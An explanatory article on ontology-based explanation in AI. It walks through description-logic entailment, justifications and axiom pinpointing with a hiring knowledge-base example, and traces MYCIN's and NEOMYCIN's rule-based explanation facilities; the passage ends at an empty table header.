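# Ontology-based explanation: knowledge-base queries as a form of interpretability

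## Knowledge bases, queries and the kinds of explanation at issue

In computer science, an ontology is a set of axioms, written in a formal logic, about how the concepts and relations in a domain connect. An axiom is a general statement that the ontology's author takes as true. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives a university example in which one axiom is that every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. A fact is a stored statement about a particular individual, such as "Mike is a professor". An ontology and a set of facts together make a knowledge base, which software can query. A query for researchers returns Mike, though nobody entered him as one. The software can also show which facts and axioms the answer follows from. Ontology-based explanation uses these facts and axioms, in several forms, to tell people why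 a system reached its conclusion.

Ontology-based explanation is older than the present worry about opaque AI, which has renewed interest in it. Much of AI now consists of trained models, which learn their behaviour from data and whose workings are hard to read. *Explanations for query answers under existential rules* (Ceylan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these "black boxes" with answering queries through an ontology, which it describes as "fully interpretable" because it is a form of logical entailment. How far that description applies depends on what people want to know when they ask why, and on whether the knowledge base played any part in producing the conclusion.

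Many ontologies use a description logic, one of a family of formal languages for describing classes of things and the relations between them. The axioms make up the TBox (terminological box) and the facts make up the ABox (assertional box). Usage varies on whether "ontology" covers both. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) equates the TBox with the ontology and the ABox with the database, while Confalonieri and Guizzardi count both boxes as the ontology. The narrower use is handier for explanation, because someone checking an explanation will want to know whether to look for a wrong fact or a wrong axiom. A wrong fact about Mike is usually a data-entry problem, whereas a wrong axiom about professors is a mistake about the domain.

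### A hiring knowledge base

*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that can illustrate most of the subject. A company is hiring, and Alice and Bob have applied. The knowledge base consists of four axioms (T1 to T4) and six facts (A1 to A6).

| | Notation | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Qualified ⊓ AI-Expert ⊑ Hired | The company hires everyone who is both qualified and an AI expert. |
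| T2 | ∃publishesIn.AI ⊑ AI-Expert | Whoever publishes in an AI field is an AI expert. |
| T3 | ∃publishesIn.Theory ⊑ Theorist | Whoever publishes in a theory field is a theorist. |
| T4 | ∃worksIn.AI ⊑ AI-Expert | Whoever works in an AI field is an AI expert. |
| A1 | Qualified(Alice) | Alice is qualified. |
| A2 | Qualified(Bob) | Bob is qualified. |
| A3 | publishesIn(Alice, ML) | Alice publishes in machine learning. |
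| A4 | AI(ML) | Machine learning is an AI field. |
| A5 | publishesIn(Bob, Math) | Bob publishes in mathematics. |
| A6 | Theory(Math) | Mathematics is a theory field. |

Names like Qualified and Hired stand for concepts, which are classes of things, while publishesIn and worksIn stand for relations between two things. The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ⊑ means that everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. The expression ∃publishesIn.AI stands for the class of things that publish in at least one AI field.

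Formal notation has to be read exactly as written. Mahmood and colleagues paraphrase their axioms as meaning that "candidates for the position must be qualified AI experts", which sounds like a requirement. But under T1, being a qualified AI expert is enough to get the job, and nothing in the knowledge base stops the company from hiring someone on other grounds. The published example also uses publishesIn in the axioms and Publishes in the facts, although both plainly mean the same relation. Software would treat them as two unrelated relations, so Alice's publications would not count towards her application.

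### What follows from it

Hired(Alice) is not stored in the knowledge base, but it follows in two steps. Alice publishes in machine learning (A3) and machine learning is an AI field (A4), so by T2 she is an AI expert. She is also qualified (A1), so by T1 the company hires her.

In logic, a statement follows from a knowledge base if it holds in every possible situation in which the whole knowledge base is true. Logicians then say that the knowledge base entails the statement. A situation settles which things exist, which things fall under each concept and which pairs stand in each relation, so the definition doesn't mention steps of reasoning. (Logicians call a situation in which the knowledge base is true a "model" of it, a use of the word unrelated to trained models.) Here the knowledge base K entails that Alice is hired, written K ⊨ Hired(Alice), because in every situation where all ten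 statements hold, T2 implies that Alice is an AI expert and T1 then implies that she is hired.

The attempt succeeds with Bob. All ten statements hold in a situation containing only Alice, Bob, machine learning and mathematics, where Alice is the only AI expert, Bob is the only theorist, and Alice is the only person hired. They also hold if the company hires Bob too, since T1 only concerns qualified AI experts and doesn't limit who else gets a job. So the knowledge base entails neither that Bob is hired nor that he isn't.

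A query can also ask for a list, such as everyone who is hired. Its certain answers are the names that come back in every situation compatible with the knowledge base. Ceylan and colleagues write this as an intersection:

ans(q, K) = ⋂ q(I), with I ranging over all situations in which K is true.

Here q(I) is the set of answers that the query q would return if situation I were the actual one. One of the two situations above gives {Alice} and the other gives {Alice, Bob}. Their intersection is {Alice}, and no further situation can remove her. There are infinitely many situations, so software does not check them one by one. It uses procedures whose results provably agree with the definition.

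### How this differs from a database lookup

An ordinary lookup checks what the tables contain. A table of hired people built from A1 to A6 would be empty, so lookups for Alice and Bob would both return "no". The knowledge base returns "yes" for Alice and "unknown" for Bob, an answer that an ordinary lookup cannot return.

That third outcome comes from the open-world assumption, under which whatever is neither stated nor entailed counts as unknown rather than false. Databases normally treat missing facts as false, which is right for a complete payroll, where anyone not listed is not on the staff. Ontologies tend to be used with data that is not assumed to be complete. *Explaining Ontology-Mediated Query Answers using Proofs over Universal Models (Technical Report)* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) describes the ontology as a conceptual layer through which users reach incomplete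 data sources. Negative conclusions therefore need support of their own. In Mahmood and colleagues' story, Bob did not get the job, but their knowledge base doesn't entail this. It would if it also contained, say, an axiom that the company hires only AI experts and another that no theorist is an AI expert.

A knowledge base can also entail that something exists without entailing what it is. Ceylan and colleagues give the example of a university where computer science and mathematics are departments, Matthew belongs to computer science, and John heads mathematics. A rule adds that every department with a member has a professor as its head. The stored data list no head of computer science, so a lookup for one returns "no". The knowledge base returns "yes", because Matthew's membership and the rule guarantee that one exists. But a query for the name of that head has no certain answer, since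 different people could hold the post in different situations consistent with the knowledge base. An explanation of the "yes" can therefore cite Matthew's membership but cannot identify the professor.

Rules whose conclusions may introduce unnamed things are called existential rules. They fit ordinary databases well because they allow relations among three or more things, while description logics usually allow only two. Querying a knowledge base with such rules is harder than looking something up. If the rules are unrestricted, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a query follows, so practical systems accept only restricted forms.

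### Three questions in one "why"

Suppose the hiring system reports that Alice is hired, and someone asks why. The person may be asking about the world, wanting to know what led to Alice getting the job. The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, calls this an explanation-seeking question. It assumes the conclusion is true and asks what accounts for it.

The person may instead doubt the report and want grounds for believing it. Hempel calls such questions reason-seeking, or epistemic, and one of his examples is the reply "Why should this be so?" to someone who has announced that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music. Nothing here takes the conclusion for granted. The two requests often call for different answers. Alice's payslip is an excellent reason to believe that the company hired her, and it had no part in the company's decision. *A Logic of Knowing Why*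 (2016) draws the same line by saying that a justification gives a reason for believing something and an explanation gives a reason for its being so. (In work on knowledge bases "justification" has a narrower, technical meaning, a smallest set of facts and axioms that entails the conclusion.)

The question may instead be what made the system produce its output. This also asks for an explanation in Hempel's sense, but of the output rather than of Alice's employment. It makes sense even when the output is wrong, and is often most pressing then. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of early AI, already distinguished the reasons for a conclusion from an account of how the program worked. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020), citing an overview by Dhaliwal and a co-author, reports that "Why" explanations in those programs gave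 the justification for a conclusion, and "How" explanations gave a trace of the program's operation.

People can also ask "why" to learn about purposes, motives and functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Bas van Fraassen's theory of why-questions. But discussions of knowledge bases tend to conflate the questions about the world, about belief and about the system, because a single list of statements looks like an answer to all three.

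Hired(Alice) follows from T1, T2, A1, A3 and A4, so anyone who accepts all five statements has to accept the conclusion, and anyone who doubts one of them knows where to start checking. How well the list justifies believing the conclusion depends on how credible its statements are. If A3 is a clerical error and Alice has never published anything, the derivation is still valid but no longer supports the conclusion.

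The list explains why Alice got the job only if the company actually decides by the policy in T1. If the director had hired Alice as a favour to a friend, and a consultant had later written T1 because it fit the people already on the staff, the five statements could all still be true and the derivation would be identical, but it would not explain how Alice came to be hired.

The list explains the system's output only if the system derived that output from these statements, whether or not they are true.

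### Feature attribution and faithfulness

When people ask for an explanation of a trained model's output, their question is usually about the system, and the most familiar kind of answer is feature attribution. A feature-attribution method gives each input a score for its share in one output. For a text of n words or word-pieces, it produces a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), which software often displays as coloured highlighting. Some methods get the numbers by deleting or masking inputs and observing the output, others calculate them from the model's internal gradients, and others fit a simpler, readable model around the case in hand. For a model that screens job applicants, the scores might put most of the weight on the number of publications and a little on the postcode, but they contain no general rule that connects publications to being hired. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of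 Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses a fact-checking case in which the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", and notes that separate scores for separate words miss the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence.

The standard for judging answers about the system is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce very plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible explanation, could mistake that explanation for the reasoning behind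 the prediction.

We can't tell whether an explanation reflects how a system works by asking readers or by measuring whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

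Tests of faithfulness therefore change what the explanation cites and observe the output. Sun describes two common tests for highlighted words. The comprehensiveness test removes the words and checks whether the trained model's confidence in its answer drops, while the sufficiency test keeps only those words and checks whether the answer stays the same. The explanation must be able to fail the test. Explanations that stay the same after the trained model's internal weights are randomised can't be about what it learned, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods that produce such explanations.

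Both interventions also work on the hiring knowledge base. If we delete A3 and rerun the query, it no longer returns Hired(Alice), but if we keep only the five supporting statements, it still does. The results are easier to interpret than those for a trained model, because a knowledge base with one fact missing still has well-defined entailments, whereas text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. However, the removal test can miss a fact that the software used to get its answer. If the company also records that Alice works in machine learning, T4 provides a second route to the conclusion, so deleting A3 changes nothing even if the software had used it.

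Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex trained model will be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a trained model's reasoning directly and the available tests can give conflicting results.

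### Where the knowledge base stands

Whether a list like T1, T2, A1, A3, A4 can be faithful depends on how the knowledge base relates to the system that gave the output.

In the simplest arrangement, the system reasons from the knowledge base. The company's software holds the ten statements, runs the query and reports Alice. If the software works correctly, its answers depend on the facts and axioms exactly as entailment prescribes, and Ceylan and colleagues' phrase "fully interpretable" fits this setting best. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want it checked, because they treat inherent interpretability as a claim until someone verifies it. They point to attention weights in neural networks, which researchers took to be self-explanatory until later studies cast doubt on them. Even after such a check, the list of supporting statements shows what the answer depends on but not how the program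 reached it, since two programs can use quite different procedures and return the same certain answers with the same supporting statements. Ceylan and colleagues count it as a benefit of explaining by sets of axioms that one can ignore the particular proof technique.

A knowledge base can also be combined with a trained model. Ceylan and colleagues describe a chess system, due to Tsamoura and co-authors, that labels a picture of a board according to whether the black king has a safe move, is stalemated or is mated. A neural network identifies the positions of the pieces from the picture. The system stores these positions as facts and uses an ontology of the rules of chess to derive the label. During training, the logical component takes the correct label and works out which sets of positions would have led to it, and the network learns from those. When the system reports mate, the rules and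 the piece positions explain how it got from the positions to the label, but not how the network got from the picture to the positions. If the network has mistaken a bishop for a queen, the derivation is valid but starts from a false fact. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* presents a more recent framework of the same general kind, which combines a language model with description logic to reason about debates. In the hiring case, a language model might read the applicants' CVs and write down A1 to A6, and a reader of the explanation would have good reason to ask how it arrived at A3.

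Finally, someone can consult a knowledge base about the output of a trained model that doesn't use it. Mahmood and colleagues introduce their hiring example with a company that uses "a model" to classify candidates, but they draw all their explanations from the knowledge base. Suppose the classifier is a trained model that has never had access to T1 to T4. It picks Alice, and the knowledge base also entails Hired(Alice). The five statements may then be good grounds for thinking that the choice was right, but they are not yet evidence of how the classifier made it. The classifier might have relied on Alice's postcode. To find out whether her machine-learning publications mattered, someone has to remove them from her application, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the classifier still picks her.

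## Explaining from a record of the rules used

A program that reasons from a knowledge base can keep a record of the rules it applies and use it to answer questions about its conclusions. The classic example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s. It questioned a doctor about a patient with a blood infection or meningitis, worked out which organisms might be responsible, and recommended drugs.

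MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. When the program asked a question, its developers could type RULE to see the rule behind it, printed in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, the team realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, which users could repeat to follow the reasoning upwards, and added HOW to follow it downwards. Some years later, the group surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind. This result does not show that MYCIN's explanations were the kind they wanted.

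### Rules and the history tree

Scott, Clancey and colleagues use RULE009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (one result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) explain in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* that the scale runs from −1 (known to be false) to +1 (known to be true). RULE009 is therefore weaker than an axiom like T1 in the hiring example, which guarantees its conclusion. An organism can meet both conditions of RULE009 without being *Neisseria*. In one consultation, MYCIN gave the same organism a certainty of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*.

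In LISP, the conclusion of RULE009 is (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800). Rule authors build every rule from a library of 60 building blocks like CONCLUDE, and each block has an English template with blanks for its arguments. The program translates a rule by filling in the blanks, so a new rule needs no explanation of its own as long as it uses the standard blocks. Because each argument has a fixed position, the program can also search the rules. If a user asks how to recognise *Neisseria*, it looks for rules with NEISSERIA in the value slot.

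MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by trying the rules that can establish it. If a rule has a condition that hasn't been settled, settling it becomes a new goal, and MYCIN tries more rules or asks the doctor. For each goal, the history tree records any question to the doctor, the rules tried, and why any of them failed. Scott and colleagues show part of one such tree.

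| Goal | Arose from | Question to the doctor | Rules tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the organism | (top of this part of the tree) | 7 | RULE009 failed at condition 1; RULE003 succeeded |
| Gram stain | Identity | 11 | None |
| Category of the organism | Identity, through RULE003 | None | RULE037 succeeded |
| Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital | Category, through RULE037 | 15 | None |

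The entry for RULE009 looks like a mistake. In the dialogue that goes with the tree, the organism is gram-negative but rod-shaped, so the rule should have failed at its second condition.

### WHY and HOW

The WHY command reads the tree upwards, from the current goal to the rule and the goal that gave rise to it. In the published dialogue, MYCIN asks question 15, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program first prints its interpretation of WHY, since the word could mean several things. It then gives the next goal up, determining the organism's category, and RULE037, which connects the two goals. It separates the conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that condition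 also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

When the user types WHY again, the program moves up another level. The category matters because it will help determine the organism's identity through RULE003. That rule treats known members of the category that respond to air as the organism does as likely identities (0.9).

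The HOW command searches down the tree to find what settled a condition. MYCIN numbers the conditions in its answers, so the user can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN looks up that goal and reports that RULE027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. For HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, the entry contains a question and no rules, so MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

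MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both give a trace. WHY shows what the program will use a piece of information for, and HOW shows where that information came from. Their names therefore don't match the division that Chari and colleagues report between "Why" justifications and "How" traces.

### Questions about the rules and questions about the patient

Scott and colleagues wanted to cover nine kinds of question. A user should be able to ask how the program made a decision, what it decided about part of the problem, how it used a piece of information, and why it needed that information. The user should also be able to ask why the program didn't reach a decision, didn't use some information, or didn't need it. During a consultation, the user should be able to ask what the program is doing now and how it will find something out.

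WHY and HOW covered only some of these, so MYCIN also accepted questions in typed English, which it matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. The program treated a question as being about the consultation if it named something in the current case, such as ORGANISM-1, and otherwise as being about its stored knowledge.

MYCIN's answers to questions about its stored knowledge don't depend on the patient. For "What are the nonsterile sites?" it lists parts of the body. For a question about how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it gives five rules, with a note that such rules generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain or the organism's shape.

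MYCIN needs the history tree to answer questions about a consultation. When one user asks how it knows that ORGANISM-1 is *E. coli*, it lists three rules, along with the running certainty, which rises from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74. It also lists the user's answer to question 9, which had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. The explanation shows that this earlier hunch contributed to the program's conclusion, which a doctor might otherwise have taken as independent confirmation of the hunch.

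MYCIN answers negative questions in two steps. When a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus, it first searches the stored rules for any that could have concluded streptococcus, and finds only RULE033. It then checks why that rule did not apply in this consultation. RULE033 requires a coccus, and the program had already established that the organism was a rod. In the hiring example, the same method would explain the program's output for Bob, though not the company's decision. T1 is the only axiom that could have led to Hired(Bob), and nothing established that Bob was an AI expert.

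These explanations are a reliable account of what the program did because they come from a record of the rules it used. However, MYCIN could translate only its rules, not its interpreter, the code that decides which rules to try and when. The programmers wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines that answer each type of question. If they had misunderstood the interpreter, or changed it later without updating those routines, MYCIN could have wrongly explained why it never tried a rule.

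### What the rules left out

The explanations worked less well for teaching medicine. Clancey (1979), one of MYCIN's developers, built GUIDON, a tutoring program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session that changed his mind about those rules. A student suggested that *Neisseria meningitidis* was causing an infection because of the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replied that the patient's age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. The program hadn't yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and the rule did not mark age as the condition that mattered.

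Age plays a different role in other rules. One rule concludes that an organism called *Diplococcus* may be responsible if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, but the age condition is there only to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The two age conditions look alike in the rules and in the history tree. GUIDON's reply accurately reported what MYCIN had concluded, but it was bad teaching.

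In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an analysis first published in 1983, Clancey traces the problem to how MYCIN interpreted "why". The program translated WHY as "In what rule does this goal appear", plus a request for the goal that the rule draws a conclusion about. A doctor might have wanted to know why the rule was correct, or why MYCIN was asking about one thing before another, but MYCIN gave the same answer in each case. Davis had already pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer in any other sense.

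One short rule had puzzled Clancey since his first months on the project: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could use this rule to choose suitable drugs for children, but the rule base did not include the reason for it, which is that tetracycline forms deposits in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey gives the age limit as eight here and as seven elsewhere, and a reader could not decide between them from the rule alone.

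Rule authors had a good reason to leave such things out. The chemistry and people's dislike of black teeth are the same for every patient, so the program gains nothing by working through them each time. The reason matters when a case is unusual. If an infection might kill a young child and tetracycline is the only drug available, a doctor who knows what the rule is for can break it and accept the stained teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not show what would happen if someone ignored it. (Whether deriving a conclusion from a rule explains it at all is a broader question.)

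It is also unclear how much of the reason for a rule to record. Explaining how tetracycline binds to bone soon requires the theory of chemical bonding, and Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. In his view, an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, and most readers are satisfied to learn that tetracycline blackens teeth. But an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but Clancey considers it a useful way to remember the rule.

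Clancey calls the missing reasons for rules "support" knowledge. MYCIN also lacked what he calls "structural" knowledge, about how the concepts in the rules are related. Its knowledge base did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium, or that a white blood cell count is part of a complete blood count. Ontologies consist largely of facts like these, so this is the gap an ontology is best suited to fill.

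The third gap was strategy, the plan for deciding what to consider next. In a description logic, the order of a rule's conditions makes no difference, but in MYCIN it controlled the order of the consultation. The rule about alcoholism requires first that the infection be meningitis and then that the meningitis be bacterial, so the program settles those two points in that order. Whoever wrote the rule was following a sensible plan, narrowing from general diseases to specific ones, but had not written the plan down. A user could see that meningitis came first but could not find out why.

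The order of MYCIN's questions sometimes followed no plan. When several rules could help with the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. RULE535 involves alcoholism and RULE543 involves steroids, so if a student asks why the program considers alcohol before steroids, the true answer is that someone entered RULE535 first. That explanation is faithful, but it would teach the student nothing about diagnosis. In one consultation, MYCIN asked three unrelated questions between two that were relevant to *Diplococcus*, which a good physician would not do.

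### Adding causes and strategy

Clancey, at Stanford, tried to supply what was missing with a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program explained the rule about alcoholism by stating that alcoholics can breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms to the lungs, and that alcoholism makes people more susceptible to infection. The reader has to fill in the other steps, including how the organism gets from the lungs to the brain.

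Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, built causal links into the rules that a program reasons with. One of their complaints about MYCIN was that it recommended a pair of drugs for a serious infection without mentioning that the drugs work better together. In their prototype, a chain of rules connects an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. The overactive gland leads bone to break down, which raises calcium in the blood and then in the urine, where stones form. Each concept has a complexity score, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions the two ends of the chain and any concept whose complexity is between the user's rating and two points above it.

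A user with a rating of 3 learns that the gland causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds the bone breakdown and the calcium in the urine. High blood calcium is too simple for a user with a rating of 6, but the program includes it because it also has a high score for importance. The program leaves steps out of these answers, but every step it includes comes from the chain it uses for its own reasoning.

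The prototype could also explain why some inferences were uncertain, whereas MYCIN would have printed only the certainty factor. For example, some compounds in the fluid around a fetus suggest that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program explained this connection and then added that the mother's blood can also get into the fluid, for instance after an injury, and produce the same result.

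When the builders did not want to break a rule into smaller steps, they attached a short written justification to it. The program displays this text but doesn't reason with it, so a mistake in the text would not affect the program's conclusions. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues saw these justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey described them as design rationales, which help people see why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but do not prove that it is right.

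The work on strategy produced a new program, NEOMYCIN. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger found that 40 pairs of MYCIN's rules repeated a single principle about circumstantial evidence without stating it. For the new program, they separated the medical knowledge from the procedure for making a diagnosis. The procedure consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and "metarules" that describe how to carry them out without mentioning particular diseases. When two possible diagnoses differ in some feature of the disease process, one metarule has the program ask a question that tells them apart.

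Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, rebuilt WHY and HOW around these tasks. When NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has a fever and the user types WHY, the program replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. If the question is about a recent hospital stay, it replies that it is looking generally into her medical history to complete the diagnosis. If the user types WHY again, the program explains the broader task behind the first. Trials showed that users had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy.

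NEOMYCIN could not justify its metarules, or explain why they came in a particular order or why one had failed. Hasling and colleagues also found that the program couldn't properly explain anything it did through ordinary code outside the tasks, so they had to rewrite two basic functions as tasks and metarules.

All of this required knowledge that nobody had written down. Untangling MYCIN's rules took many hours with the people who had written them. Clancey and Letsinger also taped interviews and classes with Tim Beckett, a physician known as a good teacher, and they describe formalising the strategy as the hardest part of designing NEOMYCIN. By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 29 tasks, 75 metarules and about 170 relations that the metarules referred to. When Clancey and a colleague recoded the interpreter in a logic language, the program ran about ten times slower and the procedure became too obscure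 to maintain, so they kept the original interpreter. In Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype, someone had to choose the scores for complexity and importance by hand.

Clancey worried that this kind of work would turn medical experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge. He also credited much of MYCIN's success to its plain, uniform rules, because people could write and test them quickly. The program had given good advice without the extra knowledge, and its rule authors had seen no need to record it.

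## Finding the facts and axioms behind an answer

MYCIN could explain its conclusions because it kept a record of the rules it had applied. Software can also explain an answer without such a record, by searching the knowledge base for a small set of statements from which the answer follows. The search needs a reasoner, a program that decides whether a set of statements entails a conclusion, but it doesn't depend on how the reasoner works internally.

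Description logic researchers call this search axiom pinpointing. According to Peñaloza's *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing*, Schlobach and Cornet coined the name in 2003, almost a decade after Baader and Hollunder proposed the underlying method.

### Justifications and minimal supports

All ten statements in the hiring knowledge base together entail that Alice is hired, but half of them have nothing to do with her job. An explanation should leave those out. Mahmood and colleagues define a justification for a conclusion P as a subset J of the knowledge base K that meets two conditions:

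1. J ⊨ P
2. J′ ⊭ P for every J′ ⊂ J

The statements in J are enough for the conclusion to follow, but they stop being enough if we remove any of them. J may not be the shortest explanation, because a conclusion can have one justification with two statements and another with nine, as long as no statement can be removed from either.

A justification can contain both axioms and facts. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2026), in *How Hard is it to Decide if a Fact is Relevant*, hold the ontology T fixed and look only for facts. Their minimal support for a query q is a set S of stored facts such that

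(S, T) ⊨ q, and (S′, T) ⊭ q for every S′ ⊂ S.

Ceylan and colleagues use the same definition under the name "minimal explanation", or MinEx. For Hired(Alice), the only minimal support is {A1, A3, A4}, the facts about Alice's qualifications, her publications and machine learning. Bienvenu and colleagues also require the knowledge base to be consistent. A contradictory knowledge base entails every statement, so two contradictory facts could otherwise count as a minimal support for any answer.

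A minimal support is enough for someone checking the stored data, but it assumes T1 and T2, so someone who doubts the hiring policy needs a justification.

### Deleting statements one at a time

The simplest algorithm for finding a justification starts with the whole knowledge base and tries removing each statement in turn. After each removal, the reasoner tests whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the algorithm puts the statement back before trying the next one. The statements left at the end are the justification, which takes ten tests to find for Hired(Alice).

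| Statement removed | Does Hired(Alice) still follow? | What happens to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | No, nothing else leads to anyone being hired | Goes back |
| T2 | No, nothing else makes Alice an AI expert | Goes back |
| T3 | Yes, it only concerns theorists | Stays out |
| T4 | Yes, no stored fact is about where anyone works | Stays out |
| A1 | No, Alice has to be qualified | Goes back |
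| A2 | Yes, it is about Bob | Stays out |
| A3 | No, Alice has no other link to an AI field | Goes back |
| A4 | No, machine learning has to be an AI field | Goes back |
| A5 | Yes, it is about Bob | Stays out |
| A6 | Yes, it is about mathematics | Stays out |

The remaining statements are T1, T2, A1, A3 and A4, which is the justification that Mahmood and colleagues give.

One pass is enough because description logics are monotonic, which means that adding statements never cancels a conclusion. The algorithm tested T1 while the other nine statements were still there, and it had removed five of those by the end. If Hired(Alice) doesn't follow from those nine statements without T1, it can't follow from the four that remain. This argument would fail in a language where a new fact can override an old conclusion, as an exception does.

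To find a minimal support, the algorithm leaves the axioms alone and tests only the facts. Six tests then leave A1, A3 and A4.

### When there is a second justification

Suppose that the company adds a seventh fact, A7, worksIn(Alice, ML), which states that Alice works in machine learning. T4 then provides a second route to the conclusion that she is hired, which now has two justifications:

- by her publications: T1, T2, A1, A3, A4
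- by her work: T1, T4, A1, A4, A7

If the deletion algorithm goes through the eleven statements from T1 to A7, it now returns the justification based on Alice's work. T2 is no longer needed, since T4 offers another way to show that Alice is an AI expert, so the algorithm removes T2 and later A3. If it goes through the list backwards, it removes A7 first and returns the justification based on her publications. The explanation a user sees can therefore depend on the order of the statements in a file.

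Software can find every justification by building a hitting-set tree, a method that goes back to Raymond Reiter. It starts from any one justification, such as the one based on Alice's publications, which has five statements. Any other justification must lack at least one of these statements, because a justification that contained all five and anything else would not be minimal. The algorithm therefore makes five branches. In each branch, it removes a different one of the five statements from the full knowledge base and looks for a justification in what is left.

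Three branches end immediately, because Hired(Alice) no longer follows if any one of T1, A1 or A4 is removed. In the branch without T2, the algorithm finds the justification based on Alice's work. That justification doesn't use A3 either, so the algorithm can reuse it in the branch without A3 instead of searching again.

Each of these two surviving branches then splits again on the members of the justification based on her work. In the branch without T2, removing T4 or A7 as well means that Alice is no longer an AI expert, so the branch ends. The same happens in the branch without A3. The algorithm can skip the branches that would remove T1, A1 or A4, because it has already found that removing any one of these eliminates the answer.

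Once every branch has ended, there can be no third justification. A third one would have to lack a member of each justification already found. The branch that removes those members would leave the third justification intact, so the answer would still follow and the branch could not have ended.

The finished tree also lists the ways to get rid of the answer. Someone can remove T1, A1 or A4 alone, or one of T2 and A3 together with one of T4 and A7, which makes seven minimal sets of removals. They are called hitting sets because each contains, or "hits", at least one member of every justification.

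Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Union and Intersection of all Justifications*, give a way to learn part of this with less computation. They call the statements that all justifications share the core, which here consists of T1, A1 and A4. To find it, their algorithm removes each statement in turn from the full knowledge base, checks whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the statement back either way. It doesn't have to find any justifications first. They also compute the union, the statements that occur in at least one justification. In the hiring case, the union leaves out only T3, A2, A5 and A6. In their experiments, computing the union directly was much faster than listing all the justifications and combining them.

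The removal test for faithfulness likewise finds only the core, which is why it can miss a fact that the software used.

Listing all the justifications may be impractical because there can be so many. If a conclusion depends on 20 intermediate results and each can be derived in two independent ways, there are 2²⁰ justifications, or more than a million.

### Several complete explanations

The university example of Ceylan and colleagues has more variety. In it, computer science and mathematics are departments, Matthew belongs to computer science, John heads mathematics, and every department with a member has a professor as its head. The full version also records that John belongs to mathematics and that he is a professor. Two further rules make whoever heads a department a member of it and a professor. If the query is whether there is a professor, the answer is "yes", with these minimal supports:

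| Facts | Rule that leads to the answer | Professor identified |
|---|---|---|
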